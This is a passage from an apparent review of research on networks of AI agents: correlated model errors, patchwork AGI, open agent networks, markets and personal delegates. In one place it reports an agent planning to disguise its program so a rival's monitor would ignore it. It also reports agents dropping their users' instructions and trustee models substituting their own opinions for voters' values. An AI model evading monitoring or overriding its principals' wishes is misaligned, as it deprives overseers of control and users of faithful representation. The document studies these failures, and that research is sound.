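Organisation also matters when some agents have a reason to lie. In Han's simulation, auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. When audits could not distinguish false reports from true ones, penalties of any size had no effect. When Han replaced the simple simulated agents with language models, none of the models' 2,400 reports was a lie, so the simulation can't show how real models would respond to audits.

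More capable agents don't necessarily help others more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where they were told to help and lost nothing by doing so, and found that capability did not predict cooperation.

Training agents as a group might help more. He and colleagues trained small Qwen agents on their own group's successful exchanges, and accuracy on hidden-profile tasks rose from 51% to 89% over five generations of training. Agents trained on their solo work improved much less. The 89% is probably optimistic, since He and colleagues also used those tasks to choose between versions. The method would be hard to use across institutions, because the hospital can't retrain the insurer's agent.

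### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Most of the groups described so far ran copies of a single model. All of Anthropic's agents were Claude models, and each group in HiddenBench and in the experiments by He and colleagues used one model. Their failures may not carry over to a network of agents from several developers. For example, copies often make identical choices, and agents in a mixed network might do so less. The successes may not carry over either, since copies could find one another easier to understand.

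A mixed network would have an advantage if its models made different mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Coming from the same company added two percentage points to this rate, and about seven on a second set of questions. On the first set, accuracy mattered more than company, and the more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even if different companies had made them.

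Combining estimates from different models helps more than combining estimates from one model, because their errors are less correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured an error correlation of about 0.91 between rough numerical estimates from one model and 0.59 between those from different models. By the formula for the effective number of agents, 30 estimates from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 from different models to about 1.65. Bertalanič and Fortuna found gains of a similar size in debates, where mixing models from different developers raised the highest effective team size from 1.18 to 1.86 on difficult general-knowledge questions and from 1.24 to 1.80 on graduate-level science questions.

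*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. This contrast with people is less secure than the other results, because the human figures come from different questions and even forecasters who are sensibly uncertain will all be wrong together when something surprising happens.

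Voting is less useful when agents make the same errors, even if one of them has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and on 98.4% of the questions, at least one was right. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that models from different developers are not necessarily independent, because developers train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and test their models in the same ways. It still finds that combining models partly helps. A difference in how readily models reach a verdict may be more useful than a difference in developer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that switching to an auditor from another developer did not reduce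 the number of errors it shared with the original judge. The gains came from pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with one that was decisive. An institution that wants an independent second opinion should probably compare the two models' past errors before relying on a difference in brand.

Shared judgement can also affect people who deal with many institutions. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the agreement between employers is probably justified, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly with all of them. But an applicant whom the models misjudge can't count on another employer to judge them differently.

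### Teams of different models

Even limited variety can help when models have different strengths. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that eight agents running a mix of models scored up to 14 percentage points higher on a logic test than eight running the best single model. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents running Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models shared notes while researching questions. Every model did better than it had alone, and the weaker ones gained the most.

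But mixed teams can find it harder to work together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams in a game with specialised roles. One team combined three sizes of Google's Gemma model, and the other five combined different model families, such as Gemini and Gemma. All six scored lower on coordination than the same models did in single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although most scored slightly higher on basic tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator did 12.6 points worse than teams that used only the stronger model, while those without one did 2 points better. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models alone and in pairs, and found that many did much worse with a partner, but that letting the stronger model go first recovered much of the loss.

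Communication can also remove the variety that makes a mixed team useful. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared teams of copies of one model with a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini on six tasks. Each team of copies failed completely on at least one task, but the mixed team never did. Yet when the agents showed one another their full solutions, their answers became alike within one round. This helped on a packing problem, where faults were easy to find. The mixed team produced a workable answer in 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for copies. On a mathematical problem where faults were hard to find, the mixed team succeeded in none of 10 attempts and copies succeeded in 6. If the hospital, the insurer and the supplier use different models, they may get more from this variety by having their agents exchange facts first, then each write down a plan before seeing the others'.

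## Can an open network of agents become more capable than any one of them?

Researchers picked the members of almost all the teams described so far, but nobody picks who joins an open network. Some researchers still expect such networks to become far more capable than any single agent. This could happen in two ways. If one agent knows contract law and another knows chemistry, the network can answer a wider range of questions than either agent, as long as each question reaches the right one. Agents could also combine their work to solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, which is harder to arrange.

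### The patchwork hypothesis

Most research on AI safety has assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single model. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. No single agent would be generally intelligent, but the group would be, because the agents would pass each task to whichever of them had the right skill or tool. For example, agent A receives a request for a financial report. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A writes the summary.

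An owner could also give one agent all of these tools, but in the financial analysis test by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a coordinated team beat a single agent with the same tools.

The argument for a patchwork is mainly economic. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents, and progress would then depend largely on better ways to connect them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork AGI could be recognised by its ability to routinely solve tasks, in many fields, that no member can solve alone. People might still do narrow jobs for it, such as physical work.

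The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a much better way of assigning tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in which better routing and protocols alone can tip a population of agents into coordination. Tests of the individual agents would not detect the change.

Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model of 2019 is a well-known earlier version of this idea. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to certain tasks, than from one all-purpose agent. They extend the idea to agents that can buy skills from one another, and they focus mainly on what this would mean for safety.

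The hypothesis depends on single agents having large gaps in their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues noted in 2025 that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list much larger achievements, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. If a single model can eventually do everything, general intelligence won't require a patchwork of agents, although specialised agents may still be cheaper.

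### Intelligence as a social product

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) makes the broader claim that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. In this account, primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, and language let people build on knowledge they had not discovered themselves. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. The Sumerian system of grain accounts worked even though the scribes who kept it did not understand what it did for the wider economy.

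Evans and colleagues see something similar inside single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce a kind of debate among different points of view before they answer, although nobody trained them to. The researchers report that this debate explains the models' advantage on hard problems, citing evidence that encouraging more of it changed how well the models did.

This is better evidence for debate than for networks. If one model can debate usefully with itself, its owner has less reason to consult agents owned by others. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) gives one reason to consult them anyway. In a single hierarchy, a cautious manager agent might suppress an unusual hypothesis before other agents could develop it, while separate groups with competing goals could each pursue their own hypotheses.

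The historical examples also involve people who already had reasons to cooperate, such as family ties, wages and laws. Evans and colleagues partly accept this. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They compare these institutions to a courtroom, which works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill.

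Genewein and colleagues start later, when AGI already exists. They describe artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and coordination among many AGI agents is one of their four routes to it. The agents could trade in a market or follow central direction. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, which a human one can't, so a very large group could need few layers of management. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of copies of one model would gain much from working together.

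These three papers are not fully independent of one another. Google researchers wrote or co-wrote all three, and Matija Franklin co-wrote two.

### What such a network would need

A patchwork needs agents with complementary skills, an easy way to find them, reliable hand-offs and a reason for each agent to take part. A centrally directed group of copies needs less, because its owner already knows where the agents are and doesn't have to pay them. But the copies have complementary abilities only if somebody gives them different tools or information. The social argument depends on different points of view, and on institutions to provide the incentives and make the hand-offs reliable.

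Specialised agents have complementary skills less often than their name suggests. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's specialised agents are often one general model with different instructions, and groups of them often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialisation. Agents from different institutions may still complement each other because they have different powers. Only the insurer's agent can approve the insurer's payment, however good the hospital's model becomes.

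Finding the right agent can also be difficult. In *DecArena*, Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) spread more than 100,000 artificial tools across networks of agents that had no directory. Each tool had one owner, and each agent could see and contact only its immediate neighbours, which could pass its request along. A task required up to five tools, and each tool's output depended on a secret key, so an agent could not guess the output. All the agents in these runs used the model Qwen3.8 27B.

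| How the agents searched | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Each agent decided from what it could see | 5.2% |
| The same, with instructions to seek help and forward requests | 7.8% |
| The first agent knew every tool's owner and the shortest route | 33.6% |
| Every agent forwarded every request to all its neighbours | 40.6% |
| Agents practised beforehand and remembered which routes worked | 53.7% |

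The last method solved ten times as many tasks as the first with the same model, which fits the claim that better routing alone can greatly improve a network. The third row raises a concern about hand-offs, because the network solved only a third of the tasks even when the first agent knew exactly where to send its requests. The agents along the route lacked this information, and each decided for itself whether to forward a request.

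Hand-offs were also easy to sabotage. One agent that deliberately sent requests in the least promising direction reduced the best method's score from 53.7% to 22.5%, and three such agents reduced it to 3.2%. A real network could avoid some of these problems by building a directory, which the experiment did not allow.

### The Superminds Test

The most direct test of a large open network took place on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had more than two million registered agents by April. Evans and colleagues had called it an "embryonic" glimpse of a future in which billions of human and artificial minds interact.

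For the Superminds Test, Li and colleagues disguised their own agents as ordinary members, posted tasks and waited for other agents to respond. They chose three tiers of tasks so that each higher tier would require the abilities tested in the tier below.

| Tier | Task | Posts | Posts with outside comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Answer an expert-level exam question | 2,158 | 35 | Comments on 4 posts included the right answer |
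| Combining information | Solve a school arithmetic problem whose facts are in separate comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 comments were correct |
| Basic interaction | Continue a count, such as 3, 6, 9 | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments were correct |

Moltbook's agents answered about 0.2% of the exam questions correctly. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%, even though Li and colleagues had turned off both models' extended reasoning.

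Nearly all of this gap came from questions that drew no comments. On the 35 questions that did, Moltbook's agents found four right answers, while GPT-5.2 found five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found seven. But the agents that commented gained little from one another. When a judge assessed each discussion as a whole, only three reached the right answer, and about three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. Li and colleagues also gave nine models the discussions, with explicit answers removed, as background reading. Three models then did better on the questions, five did worse and one did the same.

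The arithmetic problems show most clearly that ability was not the main obstacle. Solving them required combining facts from several other comments, and eleven of the twelve comments that offered a solution were right. Agents behaved in much the same way elsewhere on Moltbook, where even popular posts mostly drew single replies that led to no further conversation.

Moltbook gave its agents little reason to do better. They had no shared task, no payment and no duty to respond, so an agent that worked through a stranger's exam question would have spent its owner's computing budget and gained nothing. The result is therefore strong evidence that having many agents isn't enough to produce collective intelligence, but much weaker evidence about a market that pays for good answers or a medical exchange whose members have agreed to reply.

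It is also hard to know how many independent agents Moltbook had. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that readers can't tell from public posts how far an agent acted on its own decisions and how far it followed its user's prompts. In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) flagged 66.1% of 174,458 active agents as likely puppets. However, the most common warning sign was posting in rapid bursts, which is weak evidence because independent software agents can also post that way.

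Lu and colleagues instead attribute Moltbook's failure to the structure of the network, not the ability of the models. They found that 93.5% of posts got no replies, a few popular agents dominated the discussions, and most commenters interacted little with one another.

Lu and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the model matters too. They put 22 models into discussion groups and asked them to consider a rule about stating how confident they were. With the same group structure, almost no agents running GLM-5 adopted the rule, while almost all agents running GPT-5.4 did. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement on a rule and did not test whether groups could solve problems.

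### Open networks with a shared problem

An open network has done much better when its members shared a problem and could check their answers. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where any agent can register and work on open math problems. Each problem has a program that scores solutions, a public list of the best ones, and a forum. The site opened on March 19, and by May its agents had set new records on 11 problems.

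One of these problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, without overlapping, in 11 dimensions. The record was 593. An entrant called alpha_omega_agents found a promising arrangement of 594 spheres, although some overlapped slightly, and several agents then reduced the overlap. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the official score with a formula that was easier to optimise. It then noticed that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact solution.

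Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend this solution to 604 spheres. The open collaboration produced the method and the first extra sphere, and follow-up work started by the organisers added the other ten.

This is good evidence that agents with different owners can build on one another's work, but it does not show that collaboration was the best use of their computing power. Because a program can recognise a correct solution, the fair test is the top level of the equal-budget ladder, which Bianchi and colleagues did not report. A separate AI system, SimpleTES, later beat one of the 11 records.

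People were also involved. In *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026), a participant describes using a team of agents on one of the problems. A single name on the leaderboard may therefore stand for several agents and a person, and EinsteinArena doesn't require entrants to disclose who runs them.

*Prove2Me* (2026) presents another open platform, where agents divide hard theorems into smaller problems and reuse one another's results. Its developers are still looking for ways to reject malicious submissions and build trust, perhaps through a reputation system. This is easier in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the results, than in the hospital, where no program can determine whether an oxygen order is right for a patient who wants to visit her daughter.

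### A market for agents' work

Agents can trade work in a market where buyers have to judge its quality themselves. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) simulated such a market in *Diagon*, with 25 agents running on five inexpensive models and having five kinds of skill, such as coding or document work. Each agent had to hire others for its own tasks and could earn money by working for them. Sellers submitted sealed bids. Buyers always paid half the agreed price and decided on the rest after inspecting the work, without seeing its true score.

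Liu and colleagues compared this market with agents that did their own tasks. After computing costs, the market produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task and 1.55 times as much per dollar of computing. This suggests that agents can gain from trade when they have different skills and a reason to take part. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare the market with its best agent doing everyone's tasks, so the results don't show that the market was more capable than that agent.

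The gains also depended on the market's rules. Choosing a seller, inspecting the work and deciding what to pay used so much computation that Liu and colleagues had to bundle ten similar tasks into each contract to make it worthwhile. A one-off order like the patient's oxygen might therefore cost more to arrange than the trade would gain. Buyers also underpaid for 14% of the acceptable work. When agents could see which family of models a trading partner used, trade between families fell sharply, without the expected improvement in quality or wealth, and a patchwork could lose much of its variety if its agents did the same.

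A market that only assigns tasks, even an ideal one, can't solve a problem that none of its agents can solve alone. *MarketBench* (2026) models a cheap agent and a better, more expensive one, and assumes that each knows before bidding whether it can do a task. The cheap agent wins every task it can do, and the expensive agent gets the remaining tasks that it can do. The market therefore completes every task that at least one of them can do, without ever paying both to try. To solve a problem that neither can solve alone, the agents would have to divide it or build on each other's attempts, as the agents on EinsteinArena did. If agents didn't know their own limits, one that overestimated itself could also win a contract it couldn't complete.

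## Can an agent faithfully represent the party it acts for?

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agents their goals. An agent in a real network has to learn its goals from the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose the patient in the oxygen example, who had no agent, gets an assistant on her phone to deal with the hospital, the insurer and the supplier. It can represent her only if she has given it authority, for instance to share her test results or accept a delivery. It also has to know her wishes, including the daily walk to her daughter's flat. When her interests conflict with somebody else's, it has to be loyal to her, which she might doubt if the insurer provided the assistant for free. She also needs a way to object while there is still time to change the order.

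### Standing for someone and acting for them

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation in 1967, and her account is still a common starting point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. People can *stand for* others by resembling them, as a parliament does if its share of farmers matches the country's. They can also *act for* others by promoting their interests. Formal authority determines who holds the position but not how well they do the job. For Pitkin, representatives must promote the interests of the people they act for, treat those people as capable of judgement, and act in a way that those people don't object to.

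Much of the research on AI delegates measures only how closely they resemble the people they act for. But correctly predicting 95% of the patient's choices does not authorize a model to make any of them. The supplier could even use such a model against her, to find the cheapest equipment she would accept without complaint. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen describes the difference between acting for someone and portraying them as a logical one. Acting for someone is a relation between two parties, while a portrayal has a third element, because it presents someone *as* something, such as a patient who rarely leaves home.

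The model would need a mandate to act for her. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke. A full mandate covers the goals, scope, duration, acceptable risk and constraints. A system needs very little intelligence to have a mandate. Even a thermostat has a minimal one, because somebody set the temperature and can change it.

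*Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies the law on human agents to AI, points out that instructions are nearly always open to interpretation, so an agent has to use discretion. If the patient tells her assistant to "sort out my oxygen by Thursday", this probably allows it to send the walking test to the insurer but not to sign her up for a monthly fee. An accurate model of her wishes would help the assistant decide what her instructions leave open, which is what a delegate should use prediction for.

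The other side may also refuse to deal with an agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a properly authorised agent needs no separate right of access, because it only exercises a right that its user already has. But websites currently have wide freedom to block agents. Pattison and colleagues see a standard forming in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent would need permission from both the user and the platform. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls this unsettled question the "delegation gap".

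### How developers build a personal delegate

A developer can learn about a person from stated preferences, past behaviour or an interview. The simplest way to use this information is to put all of it in the model's prompt. The developer can also write a short profile of the person, look up the past answers most relevant to each new question, or train the model further on people's answers. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) tests a three-part profile covering the person's background, how they approach choices, and what they care about.

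Past behaviour shows what someone did but often not why. If the patient has never ordered a portable unit, she may not want one, or she may not know that her policy covers it. An interviewer can ask her which is true. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an AI interviewer spent two hours asking each participant about their life and their views on controversial issues, and based follow-up questions on earlier answers. The transcript then became the memory of that participant's agent.

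To measure an agent's fidelity, researchers usually hold back some of the person's answers and check how well the agent predicts them. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so some researchers ask the questions again two weeks later and divide the agent's accuracy by the person's consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 then means the agent predicts the person's answers as well as the person's earlier answers do.

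### How well do the copies match?

The most encouraging results come from simulations based on interviews. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, updated November 2026) simulated 1,052 American adults. Simulations that combined interviews and surveys were 72.8% accurate on questions from a large national survey. The participants' own consistency was 79.5%, and dividing the first figure by the second gives an adjusted score of about 0.92. But even simulations given only demographics were 60.4% accurate, or 0.76 after adjustment.

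In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) built "digital twins" of Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629.

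In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. They gave models each person's answers from before 2023 and counted how often the models' answers exactly matched the person's later ones.

| What the model knew | US national survey, accuracy | 19 new US studies, closeness | Dutch panel, exact matches (GPT-5.4) |
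|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | not reported | 0.734 | 47.8% |
| Demographics or background | 60.4% | 0.746 | 50.7% |
| Detailed personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 | 53.1% |

The columns use different measures, so only comparisons within a column are very useful. Personal data helped a lot in the first column, slightly in the third, and not detectably in the second, once the model knew a person's demographics. Peng and colleagues note that earlier interview-based results are hard to judge without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If they overlapped a lot, a delegate would do well on familiar topics and much worse on the unexpected questions that come up in a negotiation.

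Peng and colleagues' twins were better at ranking people than at matching their answers. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point each time, but only the twins show who feels less in control. Still, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only about 0.20. The twins' answers were closer to what the same model answered with no personal information than to what the people themselves answered.

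These errors are larger for some people than for others. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or political views and religious habits far from the middle. Jia and colleagues found no large differences by gender, age or type of household, but they didn't make the same comparison for education or income. Their models did worst with people who gave unusual combinations of answers. These people most need a delegate of their own, since a generic model already serves typical people fairly well. A patient with severe lung disease who walks every day may well be one of them.

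Agents may be particularly weak at bargaining for their users. Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of choices that involved real money, and their simulated people remained too rational in economic games. An agent could predict its user's opinions quite well and still be wrong about what she would pay.

### Judging a delegate by the outcome

An agent that words a complaint differently from its user may still get her the same result. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, therefore judge representatives by their effect on the group's decision. They write π* for the real participants' behavior and π̃ for the group's behavior when agents replace some or all of the participants. For a decision procedure τ and a way *Q* of valuing outcomes, they compare the expected value of *Q* under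 π* and π̃. The score is the largest gap across all the procedures and valuations they consider, so a perfect representative scores zero.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this with data from 2,290 people in the UK, who had discussed questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. In groups of three to five, each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person critiqued it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the critiques in the participants' place. Each model saw the person's opinion on the question and what that person had written in other discussions.

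When trained models wrote critiques in participants' place, the participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, even when models replaced everyone in the group. Critiques from untrained models lowered it significantly. A person's earlier opinions and critiques were much more useful to the models than their demographics. However, another model estimated the agreement, and nobody asked the participants whether they endorsed the critiques written for them. The task was also easier than a full delegate's, because each person had already stated an opinion on the question.

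Judging a representative by outcomes can also make it look better than it is. When a model replaced only one person, the result hardly depended on which model it was, apparently because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. If the hospital, the insurer and the supplier always ignore the patient's assistant, any assistant will produce the same order and appear perfectly faithful. The definition guards against this by taking the worst case over several procedures, but the experiment used only one. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulations that help design decision procedures, and don't propose them as substitutes for accountable people.

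### Wishes or interests?

A faithful copy of the patient would also copy her mistakes. Political theorists distinguish *delegates*, who follow the wishes of those they represent, from *trustees*, who use their own judgement about what is best. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles with GPT-4o, Claude and two smaller models, using 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted each voter's choice. As a trustee, it estimated how voting yes or no would affect the voter in the short and long term, and combined the two:

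*U* = α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value

Suppose a yes vote is worth 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while a no vote is worth 60 and 50. If α, the weight on the short term, is 0.8, yes scores 48 and no scores 58, so the trustee votes no. If α is 0.2, yes scores 72 and no scores 52, so the trustee votes yes. Someone has to choose α, and in practice that may be the developer.

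On policies where experts disagree, trustees that emphasised the long term moved towards the model's own default opinions. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its defaults for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 63% to 83%. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% for the same voters. Trustees also moved towards the expert view on policies where experts agree, such as limiting carbon emissions. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income voters.

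Because the voters were invented, the experiment can't show which role real people would prefer, but it shows that a trustee can replace its user's values with the model's own while appearing to look after her. For example, the patient's assistant might decide that rest is better for her than a daily walk. Even if the assistant is right, on Pitkin's account it should tell her so and let her object.

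### The case for representative agents

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how groups can steer AI, argues that people will need agents that represent them continuously. When many agents pass work to one another, a slight misunderstanding of the original instructions can grow with every exchange, and feedback at the end comes too late. The Project proposes putting a detailed model of the person in the system to check the other agents' work against the person's preferences, goals and values. For example, if a state planned to phase out petrol cars, each citizen's agent could estimate the effect on their family's finances and health, and lawmakers could learn under what conditions people would accept the plan.

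Such an agent would have to pass what the Project calls a "Volitional Turing Test", meaning you couldn't tell its decisions from your own. The Project acknowledges that this is difficult because people's preferences are complex and often contradictory, the agent has to know when to ask, and others will try to manipulate it.

The test itself is also open to objection because it measures how closely an agent resembles its user. An agent could pass without being authorized to act for that user. An agent that negotiates as badly as its user would also pass, even though she may want a delegate because she negotiates badly. People's preferences also change as they learn more. Some theorists go further and argue that representatives help create the preferences they claim to report, in which case the person may have no fixed wishes for the agent to copy.

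So far, the Collective Intelligence Project's own measurements concern groups. In *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model might use young urban American women's answers to some questions to predict the spread of their answers to a new one. This is better than guessing only the majority view, but as one reader commented, it "still averages people out". A model could accurately predict that 30% of lung patients want a portable unit without being able to predict whether a particular patient does. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* reports a similar worry, that a model may produce a "fluent stereotype" of a population.

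### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how agents perform once they have instructions. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal.

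Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference. They later exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

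People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did worse than those with Opus. Opus users completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The participants mostly didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. They also ranked the four sets of results without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, which could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. An ordinary customer would probably find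 a weak agent even harder to detect, because these participants could compare four outcomes and a customer sees only one.

Some of these people may have had good reasons to prefer the Haiku result, since sellers care about more than price. One participant wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and told his agent not to haggle. However, instructions about style made little difference to prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. In this market, the choice of model affected the results more than users' bargaining instructions did.

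The agents also had little information about the people they represented. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It guessed his taste impressively well but made a poor purchase, because it could not ask whether he needed another. Another agent chatted about moving into a new home, a detail that Anthropic believes it made up.

Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers from an AI company trading small items with colleagues, so the result is weak evidence of how people would feel if an agent mishandled their medical equipment. The gap between models matters more in that case, because if the insurer's agent runs a stronger model than the patient's, the patient could get a worse deal and consider it fair.

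### When the principal is an institution

A patient with mixed feelings can usually make up her mind, but an institution may have no single view to settle on. Four groups at the hospital can each truthfully say they speak for it, yet they want different things. The discharge office wants the bed back on Thursday, the lung specialists want the patient to be able to walk, finance wants to avoid an unpaid bill, and legal wants to share as few records as possible.

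This makes fidelity harder to measure. Researchers can compare a person's agent with the person's own answers, but the hospital's answer depends on whom they ask. Suppose the discharge office and the specialists agree on 60% of cases. In the other 40%, the agent can match at most one of them, so its average agreement with the two departments can't exceed 80%. Training the agent on past decisions would not remove the problem, because the agent would learn to favour whichever department usually got its way or kept the most records, even though nobody at the hospital chose that policy.

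A vote among the departments may not help either, since List and Pettit showed that majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another. The hospital could instead rank its goals in advance, for example by putting medical need before the discharge date. It would still have to decide which conflicts the agent must bring to a person and which it may resolve by itself.

If departments run separate agents, conflict between the departments becomes conflict between the agents. The nearest evidence is an Anthropic experiment, based on behaviour the company had seen in real use, in which three agents had to rewrite one program in three different languages. In one run, an agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. Such agents follow their instructions faithfully but harm the organisation they all serve.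 Even if agents reach a truce, they may not represent their users faithfully. The agents that lost a tournament, for example, dropped their users' instructions.

Outsiders need to know who can bind the institution. If the discharge office's agent accepts a concentrator and the specialists' agent then asks for a portable unit, the supplier can't tell whether the hospital has changed its decision or its departments disagree. A mandate from one named office would solve this if the same office can revoke it and the supplier knows which office it is. But the decision could still be a bad one, so departments that disagree would need a way to object before the agent commits the hospital. The specialists, for example, may be the only people there who know that the patient wants to walk.

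## Would the network's joint decisions represent the people they affect?

Suppose the hospital settles its internal disagreement, and the patient's assistant knows her wishes and is loyal to her. Every party to the oxygen order then has a faithful agent. The Collective Intelligence Project hopes that such agents will improve collective decisions by showing the group what people prefer. But somebody still has to choose how to combine those preferences, and that choice can determine the result.

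### Faithful votes and contradictory decisions

When three agents voted on the portable unit, majorities accepted both conditions for ordering it but rejected the order. This pattern is called the *discursive dilemma*, and it can occur even if every agent votes exactly as its principal would.

A third condition can make the contradiction sharper. Imagine that three insurers share a fund for expensive equipment, and each sends a faithful agent to vote. The fund should pay only if the patient needs the equipment, her policy covers it and the fund can afford it:

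| | Does she need it? | Is it covered? | Can we afford it? | Should we pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote directly on payment, they reject it unanimously. If they vote on each condition and the results determine the decision, the fund pays, although every insurer is against it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a similar example, in which workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Refusing payment respects the insurers' conclusions, but the fund couldn't give the patient a reason for it, because each condition had majority support.

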